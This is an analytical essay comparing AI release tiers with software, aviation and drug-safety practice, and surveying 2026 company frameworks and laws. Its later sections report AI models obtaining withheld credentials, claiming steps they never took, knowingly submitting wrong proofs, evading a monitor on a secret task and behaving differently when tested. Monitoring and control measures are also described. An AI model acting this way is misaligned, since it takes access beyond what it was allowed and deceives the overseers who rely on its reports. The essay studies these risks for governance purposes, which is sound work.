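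In December 2019, a bug in Chrome 79 for Android passed through all the channels. Many Android apps use WebView, a component built on Chrome, to display web pages and store data. Engineers had moved WebView's files to a new folder but left the local storage and databases behind, according to Chromium's *Migrate back context storage data to original location*. Affected apps opened as if the user had just installed them. Chromium's matrix treats lost user data as critical, so anyone who spotted the bug early could have blocked all three channels. But the change had been in a beta version six weeks earlier and no one caught the problem, according to TechNewsWorld's *Data-Munching Bug Throws Chrome 79 Android Rollout Into Chaos*. Chromium's guidance gives WebView's "tiny beta population" as a reason to take its beta bugs more seriously.

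The public rollout began on 10 December, app developers reported missing data on the 13th, and Google paused the rollout on the 14th. Google had scheduled the update for 50% of users, but only 15% had received it by then, according to 9to5Google's *Some Android apps suffer data loss after latest Chrome update*. Releasing in steps protected most users from a bug that beta testing had missed. Google released a fix on 17 December, and Mason (2019) assured users in *Chrome for Android Update* that the old data had not been lost. However, the fix switched apps back to the old files, so people lost access to whatever they had saved since the faulty update.

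An AI company could use similar labels for its access tiers, but it could not copy the way Chromium nests them. Any bug that blocks Dev also blocks Beta and Stable, whereas the coding assistant's password flaw should block internal use without blocking the phone app. Chromium's operating system labels fit better, because they let a bug block the Android version without holding up the Windows one. An AI company could label flaws by permission in the same way, so that a file-access flaw blocks every version of the model that can open files, whoever uses it. In Chromium, a bug also never blocks a release if it affects only a feature that is off by default. By the same logic, the company could launch the assistant with file access switched off.

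### Microsoft's bug bar

Security bugs need different rules because attackers look for them. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* does not lower a vulnerability's rating for affecting only a small group of users, so a critical vulnerability that exists only on Linux is still critical. It does usually lower the rating by one level if an attack depends on the victim doing something unusual.

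Microsoft grades security flaws with a table that it calls a bug bar. Microsoft (2010) explained that a flaw open to anonymous users is worse than one open only to users who have logged in. The current bars for Microsoft Windows and for Microsoft's AI systems give the same kind of damage different grades according to how easily an attacker can cause it:

| What the attacker can do | Grade when it is easier | Grade when it is harder |
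|---|---|---|
| Run any code on a server | Critical if anonymous | Important if logged in |
| Run any code on someone's computer | Critical without extensive action by the victim | Important with it |
| Put a server out of action persistently | Important if anonymous | Moderate if logged in |
| Use hidden instructions to make an AI system leak another user's data | Critical if the victim need not click | Important if the victim must click |

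Clicking a link in an email does not count as extensive action, but typing in a web address or clicking through a warning does. Microsoft considers what users must do because attacks spread more slowly when each victim has to act. Severity also depends on the target. A flaw that lets a logged-in user disable an ordinary server is rated moderate, but it is rated important if the server controls logins for a whole network.

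Much of this applies to misuse flaws in AI models. A bypass that only vetted testers can reach deserves a lower severity grade than one that any anonymous user can reach, and a bypass that unlocks access to company servers deserves a higher one. But a bypass is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, which engineers can often close by correcting a particular piece of code. A model that has learned to refuse one wording of a request may still answer another. AI companies also lack an agreed framework for describing the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), as Anthropic noted when it proposed one.

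Microsoft's AI bar does not grade harmful content, such as instructions for weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Microsoft decides only whether to investigate reports of such content, and concentrates on finished services that are open to the public or part of its products, rather than experimental or internal ones. This focus makes sense for offensive text, which does little harm if only a few engineers see it. But the password flaw fits none of the listed categories, because nobody attacks the assistant and the damage comes from what it does rather than what it writes.

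### Failure rates for small aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets numerical limits on how often aircraft systems may fail. Its guidance for small aircraft, up to commuter planes, is *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), though manufacturers may show that their aircraft are safe in other ways. The guidance defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people on board, or to kill or incapacitate a member of the flight crew, normally with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure is less severe but may still seriously injure or kill a passenger.

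| Class | Typical aircraft | Limit for a catastrophic failure, per flight hour | Limit for a hazardous failure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| IV | Commuter | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

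A given catastrophic failure may be a thousand times as frequent in the smallest class of airplane as in a commuter plane. The FAA gives reasons for this difference other than the larger number of people a commuter plane carries.

The FAA started from accident records. Single-engine planes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. The aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that a plane has about ten possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per million hours. Heavier planes had fewer fatal accidents, so it set stricter limits for them.

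The other reason was cost. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small planes, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather. Better cockpit displays help, but many owners could not have afforded them under a single strict standard. The FAA therefore introduced the four classes in 1999, and a study of a demonstration programme in Alaska later found that they had reduced accident rates. An AI company could make a similar argument for releasing an imperfect medical assistant to people who would otherwise get no advice, but it would need comparable evidence that those people come to less harm.

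A limit per flight hour permits more failures as more planes fly, and a limit per conversation would permit more as an AI company's users grew in number. The FAA's wording for commuter planes comes closer to a limit on the total, because a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose an AI company wanted to expect less than one case of a flaw in a year. If its engineers start 20,000 conversations a day, the flaw's rate would have to be below 1 in 7.3 million conversations. In an app with a billion conversations a day, the rate would have to be below 1 in 365 billion, and showing this by the rule of three would take about a trillion conversations without the flaw.

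The FAA's approach to test flights is easier to adopt. There are too few test flights to estimate a probability, so instead of applying the limits, the FAA requires the manufacturer to find and correct the root cause of any failure that affects safety, even a minor one. If the coding assistant used someone else's password once in a hundred internal trials, the company could follow the same rule and investigate the cause before arguing about the rate.

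Aviation's method for estimating combined failures doesn't carry over to AI models, whose failures usually share a cause. Engineers often calculate the chance of losing two instruments by multiplying their separate failure rates, so two that each fail once in 1,000 hours would fail together about once in a million. The FAA warns that this works only if the failures are independent, and asks for studies of common causes such as a fire or a shared design error. Every user of an AI model has the same weights, so a prompt that triggers a flaw for one person is likely to trigger it for others, and a second copy of the model checking the first may miss the same errors.

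The FAA also recognises that nobody can test complex software exhaustively, so it relies on development assurance levels for such software. These set how rigorously a manufacturer must look for and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished system. If a failure of the main system would be catastrophic, the software must meet level C in Classes I and II, level B in Class III, and level A, the strictest, in commuter planes. A company could apply this approach to the ordinary code around a model, such as the filter on password files. Applying it to the model itself would be much harder, because most of the model's behaviour comes from training and nobody wrote requirements for that behaviour.

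The FAA's probabilities also don't cover sabotage, whereas some users of a public model will attack it on purpose. A manufacturer must describe what a system is for in enough detail for the FAA to judge whether it is suitable. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the plane can fly safely through volcanic ash, because no current plane can. An AI company can't foresee everything people will ask a general chatbot to do, but it can come closer to the aviation approach by releasing the model only inside a product with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about train times.

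### Patient numbers before a drug goes on sale

Drug regulators accept that some harms will appear only after approval. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out ICH E1, an international guideline for drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The agency still lists it as current. Before approval, a company should expect to give such a drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year.

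These numbers are enough to measure side effects that about 1% of patients have within three months. If none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing among 1,500 patients. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction.

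Felbamate, an epilepsy drug, went on sale in the United States in 1993. Within about a year, doctors had reported cases of liver failure and of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Some patients died. The trials before approval had not revealed these dangers. Felbamate stayed on the market, but mainly for people with severe epilepsy whom other drugs had not helped, which in effect narrowed access to those with the most to gain.

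The guideline allows smaller trials when few people will need the drug. It may require larger ones when the benefit is small, when healthy people will take the drug to prevent an illness, or when similar drugs have caused a particular serious harm. Japan accepted trials with as few as 500 patients because it required companies to keep monitoring a drug after it went on sale. An AI developer could likewise test less before release and monitor the model afterward if it offers access through an API, but not if it releases downloadable weights.

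The rule that some patients must take the drug for a year is also relevant to AI, because some harms from a chatbot may develop slowly, as some side effects do. A company could test millions of separate conversations and still learn little about how the model affects a lonely person who talks to it every night for a year.

The patient numbers can't be applied directly to AI models. Rare drug reactions often depend on the patient's body, so cases appear one at a time among people who took the same pill. A flaw in a model can affect everyone who asks a certain question, starting on the day of release. The guideline also counts patients who take the drug for a known condition at the dose doctors intend to prescribe, whereas users of a public chatbot choose their own purposes. Doctors could restrict felbamate because they knew each patient's diagnosis, but the developer of a consumer app usually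 can't tell whether a question about a lethal dose comes from a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning a murder.

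## What company policies and laws require at each access tier

When AI companies and most lawmakers set safeguard requirements, they start with what a model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into well-protected computers, or act outside its developer's control. Drug regulators instead start with how often a reaction occurs and how many people will take the drug. The AI rules require few special safeguards for models below a certain level of capability, however often those models make mistakes. If a model is above that level, its developer must put safeguards in place before release, and the access tier helps determine which ones.

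OpenAI sets out its rules in three documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and defines two levels of capability in each area. "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability creates a new kind of risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still applied the existing capability levels when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

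Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" in areas similar to OpenAI's. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies partly on test scores. The main laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act. Several of the largest developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act.

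| Rules | Internal use | Limited access | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High cyber capability: safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use. Critical capability: safeguards during development | Vetting users can count as a safeguard | High biological or cyber capability: safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk assessment in some cases, for models that might evade oversight | Risk within acceptable levels | Risk within acceptable levels |
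| OpenAI, November 2026 stages | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model, then monitoring of all use | Vetted programmes for advanced cyber and life-science work | More tests, a system card, and outside testing of the most capable models |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Review before internal deployment, and Risk Reports | Risk Reports | Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Safety case before large-scale use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research | Safety case at a critical capability level | Safety case at a critical capability level |
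| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No separate criterion | Trusted parties can get functions that the public cannot | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and dishonesty below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK |
| EU Code of Practice | Acceptable risk before further development or use | Suggested as a safeguard | Acceptable risk, and a report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework must cover internal use, with regular summaries to the state | Exempt if mainly for testing or development | Public report by the launch date |

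A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

### Before a company's own staff use the model

At the High capability level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly requires safeguards against misaligned actions inside the company only for cybersecurity. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, but not before employees can. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI reasons that a model that could get around isolation and monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

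The distinction makes sense for the first two areas. Few of the four hundred engineers want to build a biological weapon, but all of them can connect the model to the company's servers. It makes less sense for the third area, where High capability means that a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Such a model does most of its work inside the company, yet the framework requires only security controls for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects to this and argues that internal use of such a model should also trigger safeguards against misalignment. A misalignment report for any High model that can also carry out long tasks alone would close much of the gap, but the framework lists this only as a "potential response" and does not firmly commit OpenAI to it.

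OpenAI can argue that it has contained a misaligned model by showing that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time, or that it lacks the permissions to do the damage. The coding assistant's filter on password files would support the last argument, but this framework would require the filter only if the assistant had High cyber capability. The framework would not block an assistant of ordinary skill that could use an engineer's password to delete a database.

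ailabwatch is also sceptical of arguments that rest on a model's good behaviour in tests. A model that takes catastrophic actions only rarely could pass every test and still take one after deployment. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, even three billion clean trials would prove little.

OpenAI's November 2026 rules for internal use are stricter and apply whether or not a model is rated High in cybersecurity. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them. During research, the model works in an isolated environment without internet access. Internal deployment begins when employees use it outside that environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the model can leave isolation, the company tests it for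 specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how it behaves in ordinary work.

The coding assistant's password flaw might well appear in those tests, so they come closer than the capability levels to determining which flaws block internal use. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse to employees' models as to public ones, and monitors all use of its most advanced models. By default, employees who use its coding tool must also use a second system that reviews risky actions and can send them back to the employee. But OpenAI does not give a failure rate that would keep a model in isolation. A company could find the password flaw once in 2,000 tasks, judge that the monitor would catch enough cases, and allow internal use.

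These protections require a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model uses to produce its answers. The monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The computing power needed for monitoring grows with use, so a company can more easily monitor four hundred engineers' use of a model than a billion conversations a day.

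OpenAI's requirements for Critical models begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its 2025 framework promised to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework eleven days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and delayed parts of the work, but outsiders had no revised framework in advance to check that judgement against.

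Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a requirement that would apply even earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

### Reviews and reports at Anthropic

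Anthropic relies more on published assessments of its models than on fixed conditions for each tier. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to holding back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, turned many of those requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own commitments now centre on a roadmap of safety work and on Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable.

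Risk Reports also cover models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has one section on its coverage of unreleased models and another on the review before internal deployment. Its main analysis of misalignment concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2". Anthropic concludes that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through outside customers' use. Because Anthropic has far more customers than employees, this conclusion supports ranking tiers by permissions as well as by number of users.

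The weakness is that Anthropic is judging itself. GovAI, a research institute, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worried that competitors would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it thought Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than keeping promises it would not follow. That is a fair defence of the change, but outsiders now have less to enforce. They can easily check a promise not to release a model without certain safeguards, but if the company promises only to publish an argument, it also decides how good that argument must be.

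Anthropic (2026) strengthened the checks somewhat in April. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. An outside reviewer might reasonably ask whether engineers' machines hold passwords to live servers, which a review of the public product would not cover.

### Who counts as a trusted user

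Limited access works as a safeguard when it keeps dangerous people away from the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to argue that its users will not cause severe harm, instead of showing that the model would refuse to help them. OpenAI can therefore give a security firm capabilities that it withholds from the public. xAI similarly lets trusted parties use functions that ordinary customers cannot.

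The EU Code of Practice treats limited access as one of several possible safeguards. A developer can restrict its API to vetted users, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or hold back the weights at first. Developers must keep risk at an acceptable level, and staged release is one way to do so, but the Code does not require it for every model.

Vetting users does much less to prevent misaligned actions by the model than to prevent misuse. A bank's security team is unlikely to use a model to steal, but it may give the model access to the bank's whole network. If the model then uses a password it has found, the team's honesty offers no protection. OpenAI's framework separates safeguards against malicious users from those against a misaligned model. A company that offers a trusted group fewer filters and wider permissions may reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of misaligned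 actions.

Even for misuse, the right evidence depends on how many successful attacks it takes to cause the harm. One way OpenAI can show that its safeguards hold is by looking at how often people bypassed them in earlier deployments. ailabwatch points out that this evidence might suit a harm that requires a hundred teams of attackers, but not one that a single skilled team could cause.

OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a significant change in access, such as offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means that the old one no longer applies. OpenAI's testers should also match their methods to the access that attackers will have, so before a release of weights they might fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The framework does not list a tenfold increase in users as an example of a significant change, although such an increase could make a rare bypass almost certain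 to occur.

### Before general availability

xAI's criteria are unusual because they include numbers. The company aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like chemical or biological weapons. Its other number concerns honesty. In the MASK test, researchers first find out what answer a model normally gives to a question, then put pressure on it to give a different one. xAI's criterion is that the model should lie in fewer than half of these cases.

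A published number lets outsiders check whether a company has met its own standard, which they cannot do with OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But xAI's numbers are lenient. If a model answered exactly one in 20 restricted queries, and each attempt were independent, someone who sent 100 would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. A service that received 100,000 such queries a day could answer almost 5,000 and still meet the criterion.

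xAI's limit is also the same for a hundred testers as for a hundred million users, so it allows more failures as the audience grows, like the FAA's limit per flight hour. A yearly limit on harmful answers would avoid this, but xAI would have to estimate how many dangerous queries it receives and distinguish attackers from chemistry students.

OpenAI's approach leaves more room for judgement. For each deployment, staff write a report on how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or suggest different conditions, such as a narrower launch. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice. ailabwatch complains that the standard for High models is so vague that it could apply to any dangerous capability, because OpenAI does not state how confident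 it must be that the safeguards work.

One reason to avoid a single limit on failure rates is that the right limit depends on severity, the audience and the monitoring, which vary from launch to launch. A limit strict enough for instructions on making a virus would block almost every launch if a company also applied it to bad jokes. But OpenAI could publish a limit for each launch and the assumptions behind it. Readers of the current policy cannot tell whether a flaw that appears once in a million conversations would block a launch to a billion people.

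OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The argument is that withholding a capability achieves little if attackers can already get it elsewhere. That argument applies to misuse flaws but not to misaligned actions, because a coding assistant that searches for passwords puts OpenAI's customers at risk even if a competitor's assistant does the same.

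Before launch, the law mostly requires developers to produce documents. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Signatories of the EU Code send the AI Office a fuller report on the model's risks and safeguards. They also commit to releasing a model only if its risk is acceptable, though the company makes the initial judgment.

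### Whether a government can stop a release

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not set a safety standard that a model must meet. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising less. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the document the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". OpenAI's stricter promises about internal use are in the Preparedness Framework, so they appear to be harder for the state to enforce.

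The two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. The legal one includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

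New York came closer to a ban when its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban. From January 2027, the law will instead require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Supporters of the ban wanted the state to be able to act before a disaster. Opponents doubted that anyone could say in advance which risks were unreasonable, and developers would have faced penalties for misjudging them.

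Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own rules for internal use, which outsiders rarely see. But a company doesn't need the auditor's approval to release a model, so the auditor's criticism could arrive months after launch, when users have already had billions of conversations with the model.

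Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so it could in principle order a company to move a model from general availability back to a narrower tier. The company could do this for a model offered through an API or an app, but it couldn't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The US government stopped a release without a law written for that purpose. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions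 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Export controls restrict which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. They are a blunt way to deal with a flaw, because a company that cannot verify every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone, including people for whom the flaw poses no danger. Developers also cannot easily learn from the episode what they must fix before the next launch. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

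On 10 June, two days before the withdrawal, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic had itself asked for government powers of this general kind. Companies would learn more about which flaws matter from a published power to block a release, with criteria and a right of appeal, than they do from an export-control order. But officials would have to set the criteria, and neither companies nor legislators have agreed on any so far.

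For now, a company can decide by itself to pause releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with their development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is for six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Pausing general release reduces how many people could encounter a flaw, but it does not by itself prevent a company's engineers from using the model with wide permissions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, also proposes principles for legislation.

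### Ordinary flaws that reach many people

Suppose a million people ask the phone app about the children's medicine in a year, and it gives 500 of them the wrong dose. Any of those children could be hurt, but the flaw would probably not reach the threshold in any of the American rules.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If a model gives wrong doses for cough syrup in 500 separate conversations, those probably count as 500 small incidents rather than one large one. The harm must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A wrong answer about cough syrup is none of these, however many people receive it.

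OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out such flaws for other reasons. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Bad medical advice probably fails the novelty condition because it existed in 2021, and a chatbot that slowly makes lonely people more dependent on it probably fails the last one. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet the criteria, and said it would address it through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

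OpenAI's legal framework includes harmful manipulation, but the company thinks monitoring after deployment may address that risk better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, because investigators need to see many accounts working together. However, some of the evidence then appears only once the public is using the model. A company that relies on such monitoring should keep its first public release small enough that it can act on the evidence before many people are affected.

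EU law comes closest to regulating breadth of access. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and reach is one criterion for this label. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is another criterion, but the Act sets no threshold for it.

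The reach criterion matters little in practice for the leading models, because the Act also presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The leading models passed that threshold long ago, so the extra duties apply before they have any customers. Reach matters more for smaller models that become very popular. Even then, the number of business users is a poor measure of exposure, because a single messaging company might connect the model to a hundred million people.

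The developer of a model that crosses the threshold must evaluate it further, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties lowers the permitted rate of wrong doses as the number of users grows. They could still lead a developer to look for the flaw, because the Code asks signatories to consider risks to public health and society beyond its list of dangerous capabilities. Signatories must also report serious incidents that harm people's health, so they may have to report a faulty medical answer to the EU even if it would not count as an incident in California.

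Defenders of the narrow frameworks can reply that other rules deal with ordinary flaws. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its threshold for severe harm. Product liability, consumer protection and medical-device law apply to some AI products, and the EU's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A framework that tried to cover every flaw, including arithmetic mistakes, might distract staff from severe risks such as pandemics.

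This is a good argument for having two sets of rules, but the second set mostly operates after someone gets hurt. A parent can sue over a wrong dose, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the company a reason to test more carefully. But the parent cannot tell from a published policy what failure rate the company accepted before launch. Companies could address this by publishing a table like Chromium's that shows which flaws block release at each tier, separate from their catastrophe frameworks, which would not need to list every small flaw.

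### What counts as "internal" and "preview"

Many of these requirements depend on vague terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale" internal deployment, and SB 53 refers to a developer's decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Giving a model to four hundred engineers might count as a large deployment or a small pilot. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem, which is a very large deployment when measured by activity, even if only a few people were in charge.

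*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three related problems in American and European rules. Unclear scope may let internal systems escape the rules. Assessments at a single point in time miss later changes, and companies update these systems constantly. Regulators also know much less than companies do about the systems running inside those companies. The second problem matters greatly for the coding assistant, because the company might review it in March, when it can only read files, and then give it passwords to live servers in June without any change in the number of users.

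*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, recommends that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which people and systems may use a model, and share some information about this with governments. OpenAI's November 2026 stages follow part of this advice. Under them, internal deployment starts when isolation ends, meaning when the model can reach the internet and the company's code. An engineer can check this, unlike the vague question about scale that it replaced. The 10,000 agents therefore belong to the research stage as long as they stay isolated, although isolation has to be much stronger for such a system than for a chatbot.

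Companies have had outsiders test their models at different stages. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked AI developers when this testing took place. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes one company that completed all outside tests for scheming, cyberattacks and awareness of being tested, and then began broad internal deployment. Another completed its outside tests after broad internal deployment. Testing at that point can still protect customers, but it comes too late to protect the company's own servers.

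California does require large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Outside of testing, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as such an incident, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An assistant openly using a colleague's password and recording this in its log would probably not count.

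"Preview" is also ambiguous. Under SB 53, making a model available to outsiders counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Suppose a company gives its assistant to thirty partner firms as a "research preview" and asks for feedback. If the firms' programmers use it for their daily work, the model can damage real products, whatever the company calls the arrangement. But without the exemption, a developer would have to publish its launch report before outside testers could help it find the flaws the report should describe.

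The EU definition depends less on labels. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as making it available, even if it is free, so a company can't avoid its duties by calling a product a preview. It is less clear whether the rules cover purely internal use. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may also fall outside the rules if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The engineers' assistant helps to build products that the company sells, so regulators could argue that the rules cover it. A model that has access to the company's most sensitive systems but only trains other models would be harder to classify.

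A stricter definition would also have drawbacks. If the law defined deployment by the number of users, a company could avoid it by letting ten employees direct thousands of agents. If it counted every experiment as deployment, researchers would need a full review before they could test a model for flaws. Permissions are a more useful boundary for misaligned actions. A company could require a new review whenever a model gains access to the internet, live servers or passwords, whether its users are employees, preview partners or paying customers.

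## The same model released at different breadths

Companies' release decisions show more about how they weigh a flaw than their written policies do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that could break into well-protected software, and each offered such a model to different groups on different terms. Three of these releases are documented well enough to trace each decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

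Until early 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company changed this because the model looked much more capable than its predecessors during training, and the company worried that it might damage its own systems. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new model out of tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

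The group ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. Its members replayed a week of coding requests from staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused to steal either. But it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for hard maths problems. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing a secret task without a monitor noticing. The group found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Wide internal use began on 24 February with these flaws still in the model.

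The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In several, early versions of the model obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, for example by reading the memory of running programs. This closely resembles the coding assistant's password flaw. Anthropic gives several reasons for missing the behaviour. Its automated tests do not imitate very long working sessions well, rare behaviour only shows up across many sessions, and a one-day limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The company also had to choose between a small group of testers, which limited the damage the model could do, and a larger one, which would have tried more of the tasks that staff later gave the model.

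Problems found during internal use led Anthropic to change the training several times. The most severe incidents all involved versions that predated the most effective of these changes. But some outside pilot users had also received early versions, and the final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

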